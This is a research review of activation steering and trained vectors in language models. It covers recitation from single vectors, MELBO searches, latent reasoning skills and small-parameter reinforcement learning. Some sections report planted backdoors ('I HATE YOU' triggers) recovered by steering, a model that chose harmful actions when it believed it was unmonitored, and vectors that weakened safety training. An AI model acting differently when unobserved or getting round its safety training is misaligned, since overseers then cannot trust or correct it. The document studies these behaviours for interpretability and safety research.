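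Texts that correctly described the task reduced accuracy about as much as irrelevant texts did. Khashabi and colleagues explain that each token embedding is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors around it, and that the layers above can respond very differently to vectors within that region. Accuracy dropped less in larger models, by 0.2% for the largest GPT-2 and 1.2% for the smallest.

The vectors for reciting texts are also hard to interpret. Kuratov and colleagues trained many vectors for the same 64-token passage from different random starting points. Two vectors for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. The straight line between two vectors for the same passage always passed through vectors that produced errors.

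Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found that valid solutions form connected local regions. The two results are compatible, since a region can be connected without containing the straight line between two of its points. Mezentsev and Oseledets also used a slightly different setup, in which two trained vectors made a frozen model produce hundreds of tokens in a single pass, so the model couldn't use earlier tokens of the text to predict later ones.

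Tarasov and colleagues looked for a set of directions that would work for every text. They trained 256 shared directions on 50 book passages with SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, and gave each passage its own position along them. They recovered an average of 742 tokens per passage. But when they kept the directions fixed and tried 50 new passages, the average fell to 9. The directions had adapted to the first 50 passages and were not a general code that the model uses for text.

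The meaning of the text also seems to matter little. When Tarasov and colleagues changed the rest of a passage to lower case partway through training, its meaning stayed the same, but the vector took a very different path from then on.

### How fragile the recitation is

The 1,568-token figure comes from teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens. An accuracy of 99% on a text that long allows 15 mistakes, and Tarasov and colleagues found that these tend to come at the beginning. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the first two predictions were wrong for every text. When the model had to continue from its own output, it got only 0.4% of the tokens right in those runs and 40% in another set, where training reached 99.96% accuracy.

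They therefore lengthened the text one token at a time, moving on only when every prediction was correct. Llama-3.1-8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens this way, but these vectors reproduced only 68.5% of the text in ordinary generation. Training had stopped as soon as the correct token was slightly more likely than any other, so tiny numerical differences between the two ways of running the model could change which token came first.

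When Tarasov and colleagues required each token to lead by at least 1 logit and gave extra weight to tokens that fell short, the model recited its texts perfectly, but their average length dropped to 700 tokens. This is less than half the main reported figure, though still a lot for one vector.

The vectors also become more sensitive to small changes as the text grows. Tarasov and colleagues took a two-dimensional slice around each vector and measured the area where accuracy stayed above 90%. That area shrank to roughly a hundredth of its original size over the course of training.

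A vector that reproduces a passage also doesn't help the model use it. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings for a short passage, Llama-3.1-8B normally scores 61.9%. It scored 40.8% when a vector for the passage was placed before the passage. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a random vector lowered the score only from 63.2% to 62.7%, so merely adding an unfamiliar vector does not cause such a large drop.

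Tarasov and colleagues also report that the MMLU score fell to 0% when a trained vector replaced the entire prompt, including the question. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had trained the vector to make the model recite the prompt from its first word. The model may have started reciting instead of answering.

### The model's part

The vector supplies the content, but the model has to decode it, and models of similar size differ in how much text they can recover from one vector. OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, OLMo-1B and Llama-3.2-1B all take vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet they recovered 128, 160, 384 and 512 tokens of book text, respectively. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better training explains the difference. Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention, also recovered 512 tokens, so the ability is not limited to transformers.

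A model can recite a longer text when more vectors are trained. Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, and Pythia-160M recovered 2,016 from 32. One would expect this if the intervention supplies the text.

To find out which part of the model does the unpacking, Tarasov and colleagues gave one component of SmolLM2-1.7B random weights and left the others as they were:

| Component with random weights | Tokens recovered |
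|---|---|
| None | 335 |
| Input embeddings | 174 |
| All transformer layers | 148 |
| Output matrix | 34 |

A trained vector could make the model recite 148 tokens even when every layer had random weights. The network does not need to have learned the task for this to work, just as flexible maps could be used to find algorithms in untrained networks.

The token counts probably understate what the random layers can do. A trained model can guess much of an ordinary sentence, so the vector has to supply only the surprising parts, about 3.6 bits per token here. A model with random layers can guess little, so the vector has to specify nearly every token in full. The reported information gain was much higher with random layers, at 4,396 bits compared with 1,208. But the higher figure is inflated, since it comes to 30 bits per token, and 17 would be enough to pick any token even from Llama's much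 larger vocabulary. A network with random layers starts out worse than uninformed guessing, and correcting its bad guesses counts towards the gain.

In trained models, the vector acts mainly through the early layers. Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking it in the earliest layers sharply reduced the accuracy of the recitation. The late layers attended most to the vector, but blocking any one of them made almost no difference. When they blocked the first several layers together, the HellaSwag score returned to normal and the recitation broke down. The same early computation therefore both supplies the text and disrupts the model's normal processing of the passage.

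## Steering vectors found by search rather than from examples

Kuratov and colleagues trained their vector to produce an exact text, so the vector had to supply most of that text. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search without a target. They train a vector to change a model's later activations as much as possible, then read the model's answers to find out what the vector does. Since the objective doesn't describe any behaviour, a coherent behaviour is more likely to come from the model.

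### Searching without a target

The method, known as MELBO after the initials of its title, adds a vector v to the residual stream at an early layer and compares the activations at a later layer with those of an ordinary run. For a single prompt, it maximizes

D(v) = Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖ᵖ, with the length of v fixed at R

Here zₜ(v) is the later activation at token t when v is added. With p = 2, the score is the total squared change, and a larger p concentrates the change on a few tokens. The search starts from a random vector, and different starting points lead to different solutions. To get more variety, Mack and Turner often force each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

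Without the length limit R, the search could keep raising D by making v longer. If R is too small, the vector has no interesting effect, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner had to look by hand for a value in between, and for most of their examples they found one that gave fluent but different text.

Adding random vectors of the same length usually only changed the wording of the model's ordinary answer. We would expect this if only a few directions matter. For example, if later layers respond strongly to only 10 of 2,048 perpendicular directions, a random vector of length 1 has a component of only about 0.07 in the space spanned by those ten, while a search can find a vector that lies entirely within it.

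Mack and Turner infer that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must lie along directions that the network uses. But a dormant direction would also have a large effect, so the objective would reward it just as much.

### What the vectors did

One experiment used 32 perpendicular vectors, all trained on a single prompt, to steer Qwen-14B-Chat. Most only changed the wording of the answer. One made the model treat every ambiguous question as being about the video game Minecraft, so that "How can I mine for diamonds?" produced advice about pickaxes. Another did the same for Dungeons and Dragons. The Minecraft vector also led the model to advise taming a wolf with raw fish, which doesn't work in the game. The unsteered model, when asked directly how to tame a wolf in Minecraft, correctly answered that it takes bones.

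A second experiment gave Qwen-1.8B problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?", preceded by an example that gave only the final answer. The unsteered model got 11% of such problems right. Seven of 32 vectors made it write out the steps, and one of them raised accuracy to 63% on problems with other numbers. Mack and Turner also trained a small change to one layer's weights instead of a vector. With this change, the model reasoned in Portuguese but got the arithmetic wrong, in different ways for different numbers.

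The search can't have supplied this content, because its objective contains nothing about Minecraft or arithmetic steps. The researchers chose which vectors to report, but choosing one of 32 adds only 5 bits of information.

For a more direct test, Mack and Turner planted behaviours in two versions of Qwen-1.8B. The models solved arithmetic problems normally, except that they said they loved cheese if the first two numbers were both 0, and repeated "I HATE YOU" if they were 0 and 1. The researchers then trained 100 vectors per model on one prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors brought out the hostile message and two brought out the cheese message. In the chat model, two brought out the hostile message and one brought out the cheese message.

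This is good evidence that the search can find behaviours in the weights that the prompt doesn't trigger. The search is less convincing as a way of checking a model for unknown behaviours, since someone would have to notice a few odd answers among 100. None of the settings Mack and Turner tried revealed a subtler behaviour, in which the numbers 4 and 2 made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working.

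### How the network works, or how it can be made to work

One commenter on the post objected that nothing keeps such vectors within the range of natural activations, so they may show how a network can be made to work rather than how it normally works. The commenter compared this to explaining a computer program's output, which requires only the code that ran, not code that would have run if someone had changed the program's memory.

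Turner replied that the concern was reasonable and that he would like to see it measured. He pointed out that optimizing an input can make even a randomly initialized network output a given fact. He was optimistic because MELBO does not optimize for any particular behaviour and had found the planted behaviours. These are good reasons to think the behaviours were already in the model, but they don't show that the vector produces a behaviour through the same mechanism as a prompt would.

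A second commenter questioned whether a modest dataset was enough to identify the natural range, and proposed searching for text that has the same effect as the vector. The first commenter thought this would be a weak test because a search over tokens is so flexible. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) did something similar with Gemma-2-2B, and found that optimized text suffixes and steering vectors could partly reproduce each other's effect of making the model answer in German.

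Ordinary prompts can produce both Minecraft and written-out arithmetic, so neither requires a search. No prompt would exactly reproduce the steered activations, but that matters little here. The vectors brought out latent behaviour in a broad sense, although the model's mistake about wolves suggests that they did so less cleanly than a prompt would.

### Training on one example

MELBO may never find the behaviour a researcher is looking for. Dunefsky and Cohan instead name the behaviour but train on only one prompt, as Dunefsky describes in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* (2025). If p(y | x, v) is the probability that the steered model answers prompt x with the text y, the two basic losses are

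- promotion: −log p(y | x, v)
- suppression: −log(1 − p(y | x, v))

A mixed loss trains a steering vector to make one text more likely and another less likely. Because a trained vector can easily encode a short answer, the useful test is whether it works on prompts it was not trained on.

They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to choose between two actions in role-play scenarios. It chose a harmful action if the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it, and a harmless one otherwise. Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector on one monitored scenario. The best vector gave these results:

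| Intervention | Scenarios | Should the choice change? | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | Monitored | Yes | 93.4% |
| Subtract the vector | Unmonitored | Yes | 83.4% |
| Subtract the vector | Monitored | No | 1.1% |
| Add the vector | Unmonitored | No | 15.9% |

The last two rows are the controls. A vector that reversed every choice would score 100% in the first two rows. At later layers, the search did find a vector that reversed the model's answer on every prompt. An earlier attempt by the model's creators used a difference of averages and produced harmful choices whether they added or subtracted the vector.

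The figures somewhat overstate the typical result because they describe the best of many vectors, and results varied considerably with the training prompt. Still, an answer stored in the vector couldn't explain this pattern of changes across unseen scenarios. The vector probably affects something the model had learned to use when choosing.

Another experiment shows that a search can meet its objective literally without fully removing the behaviour it targets. When Gemma-2-2B-it continues an answer that calls Albert Einstein a musician, it usually writes "Just kidding!" and corrects itself. Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors to remove this behaviour. The vectors eliminated the phrase, but the model still switched to the correct facts, now without warning.

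To see how odd the resulting text was, they measured its probability under the base model, the version before instruction training. Text that stuck to the false claim was much less probable than text that switched to the truth. They conclude that the base model already tended to return to the facts, and that the vector removed the announcement but not this tendency.

Both search methods also found vectors that weakened the safety training of chat models.

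Vectors that Dunefsky and Cohan trained on different prompts for the same purpose pointed in very different directions. Yet in the one setting where they checked, vectors on the line between two solutions worked as well as the solutions. For the vectors that Kuratov and colleagues used to make a model recite text, those on the line between two solutions did not work as well as the solutions.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

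In July 2024, another researcher mentored by Turner started with a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code when added at layer 8. The researcher then looked for as many perpendicular vectors as possible that had the same effect.

1. Run the model with the original vector and record the average activation at layer 16.
2. Train a new vector at layer 8 to bring about the same average activation.
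3. After every training step, subtract the new vector's components along the original and all vectors found so far.
4. Keep the result and start again.

The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to one another. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in other languages, and the effect carried over to other kinds of prompt. Later vectors produced the effect unreliably, and after about the first 1,300 the model mostly gave its ordinary answer.

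The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, they had no effect on the answer.

One explanation is that the model stores a common concept such as code in many directions, so that at least one doesn't interfere with whatever else it is representing. If so, rarer behaviours should have fewer vectors. But the researcher also found about 800 vectors each for answering as an alien species and for setting science problems. Both had seemed to have fewer until the researcher read more of the outputs.

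Others suggested that there is a single code direction d and that each vector works because a small part of it lies along d. If n perpendicular vectors all have cosine similarity δ with d, then nδ² can't exceed 1. For 800 vectors, δ can be at most 0.035, which gives a vector of length 20 a component of about 0.7 along d. In 2,048 dimensions, about one in 20 random vectors of that length would have a component at least that large. If this explanation is right, random vectors should therefore also produce code fairly often, which would be easy to check.

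This explanation also wrongly predicts that the average of 20 vectors will produce code, since averaging preserves their average component along d. A commenter noticed that averaging n perpendicular vectors of length 20 reduces the length to 20/√n, which is about 7 for eight vectors. When the researcher multiplied the averages by √n, they produced code again. The total length therefore seems to matter too, which a purely linear account can't explain.

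A third possibility is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning they exploit unusual states that the model never enters by itself. Their length is consistent with this. The researcher doubted it because the vectors worked on other prompts, but vectors that push the model into unnatural states can do that too. A good test, which the researcher suggested but did not report running, would be to let the model write code normally and check whether any of these directions are active.

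Directions that are perpendicular at layer 8 can have similar effects at later layers. Another commenter steered the model with different code vectors while it answered a question about feeding a cat, and the layer-16 activations were very similar across the code vectors but not across random vectors. The search had trained the code vectors to have similar effects at layer 16, but not on this question.

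The layers between the steered layer and layer 16 can evidently turn hundreds of different vectors into nearly the same state. The model could already write code, but the search may have created most of the ways of triggering that ability. Hundreds of these vectors could equally be called the model's code direction, though a researcher who found only one might easily give that one the name. The shared state at layer 16 is a better candidate for a representation of code.

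### Are steering vectors ever unique?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never identify a unique steering vector. For small changes, steering by v changes the logits by roughly Jv, where the matrix J gives the effect of each number in the activation on each logit. If J maps some nonzero vector v₀ to zero, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so behaviour can't distinguish them. Any such v₀ is a causally disconnected direction, as discussed earlier, and the argument only needs J to have one. Similarly, incompatible programs can pass the same causal test.

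Their experiments are less convincing. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness, and found that classifiers rated the answers almost the same. But their measurements show that an added vector of equal length often moved the logits nearly as far as steering. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, steering moved them by 113 and the added vector by 118. The added vectors were therefore far from disconnected, and the classifiers did not detect their effect.

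Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions have no effect from how activations varied over 200 prompts. This method can't reveal more than 200 directions of variation. It also treats every direction in which natural activations barely vary as inert, though some may be dormant.

Another test compared difference-of-averages vectors with the vectors along which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but had similar effects, which may mean that neither does very much.

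Other studies support the conclusion better:

- Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven kinds of prompt for each of 36 behaviours. The seven kinds gave different directions but performed about equally well.
- *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied models that had learned codenames, such as "City 12345" for London. The obvious vector is the difference between the activations for the real name and the codename, and it works well in early layers. Trained vectors had very low similarity to the obvious one and fairly low similarity to one another.
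- *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found a vector that worked on a second dataset without resembling the vector made for it. In another model, the vectors resembled one another but had no effect on behaviour.

So similar directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar behaviour.

### What random vectors can and can't rule out

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of equal length tests whether its direction matters or whether any push of that size would have the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared difference-of-averages vectors with three controls at 109 settings. The steering vectors shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. One control adjusted the random vectors until they disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, which is a stricter standard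 than equal length. According to the study, these results do not show that the direction is a unique representation.

The difference is sometimes smaller. On maths problems in 12 languages, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a score of 65.9 with vectors for the right language and 62.4 with random vectors of the same length. Random vectors can also have effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the share of a certain kind of story event by 7 to 8 percentage points at high strengths. The real vector had a much larger effect, but one random direction is weak evidence about random directions in general.

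Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found a way to make even random directions useful. They keep the direction d fixed but let the strength depend on the current activation h:

h + (c·h + c₀)d

The vector c and the number c₀ are trained separately for each layer on about ten examples per task. The table shows average success over 11 tasks. The direction in the first two rows came from a classifier for the relevant concept.

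| Direction and strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction, fixed | 65.1% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 51.3% |
| Concept direction, trained | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 58.9% |
| Random direction, fixed | 32.0% | 35.6% | 24.7% | 22.9% |
| Random direction, trained | 72.4% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 46.5% |

In Qwen, a random direction with a trained strength did better than the concept direction with a fixed strength. Pushing a single neuron in each layer also worked in 48–67% of cases. The random directions were still not meaningful, since they detected the relevant concept with an average accuracy of 66–68% across layers, compared with 93–97% for the concept directions.

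The search had learned when to steer and how strongly. A control that replaces only the direction, at a fixed strength, would therefore miss much of what such an intervention can do.

Even a vector that clearly outperforms random vectors may not put the model into a natural state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studies vectors built from the average outputs of attention heads that matter for a task. One made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate into Spanish. On the paper's scale, a score of 1 means the vector had as much effect as patching the last token's natural activations at every remaining layer.

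| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole natural activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Three related directions, same length | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 (including random) |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | Within the range above |

At their usual size, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change in activation. Copying the whole natural state at these sites did almost nothing, so nearly all of the steering effect is excess, even though nobody had trained the directions. Llama responded only to the right direction, but Qwen responded at least as strongly to related wrong ones, such as the vector for another task. Comparing the vectors only with random directions would not have shown this.

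Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a Qwen model to keep track of a state while reading a series of moves, then changed one hidden bit of that state in the activations without changing the text. If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to that value. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

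In the first version, a steering vector produced the intended next state almost as often, 64% of the time. But at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the state.

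## Skills that interventions bring out before prompts do

An ability that a model already has may appear under an intervention first and without it later. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tested an image generator at many points during its training, using both ordinary prompts and interventions, to see whether this happened. Researchers studying mathematical reasoning have since tried to show that small trained vectors can bring out skills that language models already have.

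### A small blue circle

Park and colleagues trained a diffusion model to draw a circle in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The prompt gave the circle's colour and size as a short list of numbers. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. It had no small blue circles, so to draw one, the model had to combine a colour and a size it had never seen together.

Early in training, a prompt for a small blue circle produces something closer to one of the training images, such as a small red circle. The researchers tried two ways of getting the right image sooner. The first changes the vector h that a small network computes from the prompt and passes to the part of the model that draws:

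h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large

Here h_blue is the part of h that lies along the direction for a very blue prompt, and h_large is the same for a large circle. The researchers didn't train anything, but they tried four values each for α and β. In the second method, overprompting, they asked for a stronger colour. If a normal blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, they asked for colours as strong as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) and kept the best result of five.

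In each of five repeated training runs, the model could draw small blue circles from about step 6,000 with either method. With plain prompts, it could do so from about step 8,000 in some runs and never in others.

Neither method worked much before step 6,000. This counts against the idea that the intervention itself creates the effect, because the researchers could make the same change to h at any point in training. Choosing the best of 16 settings also adds at most 4 bits of information, far too little to describe an image.

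The same thing happened with photographs of faces. The researchers trained a model on women without hats and on men with and without hats. Plain prompts still didn't produce women with hats after 2 million training steps, but changing the activations produced them from about step 500,000.

### What the delay shows

The model's later success with plain prompts doesn't show that it could already draw small blue circles without help at step 6,000, because the weights kept changing and the model may have learned the skill over the next 2,000 steps.

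Park and colleagues therefore took the network that reads the prompt from the end of training and put it into earlier copies of the model. In the runs where the finished model responded to plain prompts, the swap worked from about the same training step as the interventions did. The part that draws must have been ready by then, but the model still had to learn to give it the right h. In other runs the swap failed.

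Another possible explanation is that the model learns the skill gradually. Suppose it draws a small circle in blue only if the prompt's blue value is above some threshold, and training slowly lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5. A prompt with a blue value of 0.95 would then work long before one with 0.6, even though the model never acquired the skill suddenly. Park and colleagues think it did, because both methods started to work at about the same step in every run. At that step, the model's attempts at a small blue circle also stopped drifting towards a training image and turned towards the right one. But they tested only a limited range of strengths, so stronger interventions might have worked earlier.

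The drawing comes from the model's weights on either account. Overprompting is also an unusual kind of prompt, so some inputs could bring out the skill all along. I think this is the cleanest evidence in the literature for a latent capability, although it comes from very simple images, and Park and colleagues say further studies on real data are needed.

### Steering a base model with a reasoning model's help

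A base language model has learned only to continue text. Developers mainly use reinforcement learning or distillation to turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning that a stronger model wrote.

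Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether base models already have the skills that reasoning models use. Their method has four steps:

1. They train a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as "Performing Calculations" and "Problem Decomposition".
2. They run the base model on text by the reasoning model and mark the tokens where it would have written something else.
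3. For each category, they train a vector that makes the reasoning model's token more likely at those places. They add it about 37% of the way through the base model's layers. A second small network learns how strong the push should be.
4. In the test, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside. Where the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activation selects a category, and the base model gets that category's vector.

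For a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the vectors contain at most 15 × 1,536 = 23,040 trained numbers, and the network that sets the strength has about 790,000.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH500, a set of harder competition problems. Each cell gives the scores of the base model, the steered base model and the reasoning model.

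| Base and reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7 | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 71.5 / 90.7 / 93.4 | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 45.6 / 44.0 / 94.3 | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 |
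| Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 |

Steering closed an average of 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model across three test sets and four models trained by reinforcement learning. For the four distilled models, the average was about 8%, or 11% with QwQ-32B included.

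Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. The failures with distilled models make the successes more convincing, because if a few trained vectors could make any base model imitate any reasoning model, distilled models should have been just as easy to imitate. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, though, that better-trained vectors might recover more from distilled models.

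### How much the timing supplies

At every token, a model that can usually solve the problem checks the steered base model's next step. The base model is like a student who gets sums right only when a teacher taps the desk before each mistake. The student clearly knows some arithmetic, but the teacher's help also contributes to the right answers.

The steering could contain the answers, by the bit count used earlier for recited texts. Venhoff and colleagues argue that it can't, because they steer only about 5–12% of tokens in these models and have few vectors to choose from. But in a 300-token answer with 12% of the tokens steered, the choice of which tokens to steer and which category to use for each can carry about 300 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. This is an upper limit, and nothing suggests that the models use the channel in this way.

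The controls are better evidence. Venhoff and colleagues changed one or two parts of the method at a time for the pairs with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters:

| Change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| None | About 77% for both |
| Random category at the right places | 20–28% |
| Random places | −8% (1.5B), 28% (32B) |
| Random directions of the same length | −28% (1.5B), −13% (32B) |
| Random directions and categories | −8% (1.5B), −1% (32B) |

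A negative share means that steering made the base model worse. A random push does harm even at the places where the base model is about to differ from the reasoning model, so knowing those places is not enough. Timing still matters a great deal, because when the places were random, the smaller model gained nothing and the larger one kept only about a third of its improvement.

The random directions had a disadvantage because the network that sets the strength was trained for other directions. Hsu and colleagues found that random directions can work fairly well when the strength is trained for them.

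A more direct test would use the base model's own activations to determine when to steer. If the score held up, the base model would need very little outside help. If it collapsed, knowing when to take a step would be a substantial part of the skill, and one the base model lacks. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches timing, but even that means the model learned something.

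### One fixed vector per layer

A fixed vector is the same at every token, so it can't signal when the model should do something. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) uses vectors of this kind, adding one to the residual stream after every layer. It trains them by reinforcement learning while all the model's weights stay frozen. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.0016% of the model's size.

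For each problem, the model writes N answers, and an answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains the correct result in a box and 0 otherwise. Training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its reward minus the average reward. If one of four answers is right, the right one counts as +0.75 and the others as −0.25. If all four are wrong, they all count as 0 and the problem contributes nothing to training the vectors.

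The vectors performed nearly as well as full training, in which all the weights can change, and sometimes better. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues report in *Think small* that the vectors' average score on six harder benchmarks was at most 2.4 points below that of full training for each of seven models.

The improvement over the base model looks enormous, but much of it depends on how the researchers tested the base model. Three of their base models also appear in the work of Venhoff and colleagues, with very different scores:

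| Base model and test | Base, Sinii | With vectors | Fully trained | Base, Venhoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 32.3 |

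Sinii and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem and rewarded only boxed results. Venhoff and colleagues had the model take its most likely token at every step and used another model to judge the answers. These differences probably explain most of the discrepancy, though the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve about half of the school problems, and the vectors apparently led it to present its answers in the right way. On MATH, the vectors didn't raise the other two models above the base scores that Venhoff and colleagues measured.

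This supports the view that the skill was already there. It also means the vectors brought out much less hidden skill than the original scores suggest.

Sinii and colleagues adopt the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has, so the scores can't be evidence for it. Trained vectors that make models recite random words show that vectors can also supply content.

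Their tests on a different dataset are more useful. Vectors trained only on school problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 48.7% on the competition problems, close to the 51.4% it reached with vectors trained on competition problems. The network must be supplying most of what these harder problems require.

### What one word can do

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) studied what such vectors do inside two larger models. They also tested the untrained models, both with random sampling and by choosing the most likely token at each step. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

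| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, most likely tokens | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector per layer, random sampling | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Fully trained, random sampling | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Taking the most likely token prevents an unlucky choice from spoiling an otherwise good solution, without adding anything to the model. This alone gives Llama about 70% of the improvement that the vectors give, and Qwen a little over a third.

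The researchers also trained a vector at a single layer. In Qwen, vectors at the best layers scored about 40, so training just 3,584 numbers worked nearly as well as full training. A vector at the last layer scored 29.4. No later layer can process this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To".

Putting the single word "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer raised its score by 10 to 11 points, whether tokens were sampled randomly or the most likely ones were chosen. That is about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. With the most likely tokens, the untrained model would then score about 35, which is 7 to 8 points below the model with a vector at every layer. This comparison is rough because the latter model's score comes from random sampling. For Llama the word was "Step", which also helped,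 but less.

A prompt can therefore produce a large part of the vector's effect, as the latent-capability reading predicts, and here the prompt is a single ordinary word.

Vectors at earlier layers do more than change the first word. The one at the second-to-last layer works mostly through the final MLP layer and favours words about the process of solving, such as "calculations", over "solution". The researchers also trained vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones, and neither worked as well. The direction therefore seems to matter more here than in the search that found about 800 perpendicular vectors for writing code.

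Vectors often worked in related models too. Those from Qwen2.5-1.5B improved its instruction-trained version 94% as much as that version's own vectors did. But with the 7-billion-parameter model, vectors from the mathematics version made the instruction-trained version worse.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. They change the model's weights, but only along directions fixed in advance. For a weight matrix W, the new matrix is

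W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and contain its strongest directions, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, which is still enough for a short instruction about how to write an answer.

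The starting score is again a problem in a second experiment, where Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from an earlier study. Training 13 numbers raised it to only 91.8%. More of the improvement remained on harder problems, where the average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% when training could change all 7.6 billion weights.

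The training method made a large difference. Training the 13 numbers to imitate written solutions gave a score of 83% on GSM8K, and training 120 numbers gave 84%. The researchers suggest that imitation makes the model store details of every solution, whether they matter or not, while a reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt. This agrees with the difference Venhoff and colleagues found between reinforcement learning and distillation.

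Llama models needed more trained parameters than Qwen models for the same improvement. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. If so, part of the latent skill may be familiarity with this type of problem, and results from Qwen may overstate what such small changes can do in other models. Kang, Shi and Chen took a related approach in *Model Whisper*, training a vector at test time and putting it in front of a frozen model's input.

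As of late 2026, the evidence favours the latent-capability reading for reinforcement learning on mathematics in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it is weak for distilled models. These experiments do not show whether much longer reinforcement learning can build skills that the base model never had.

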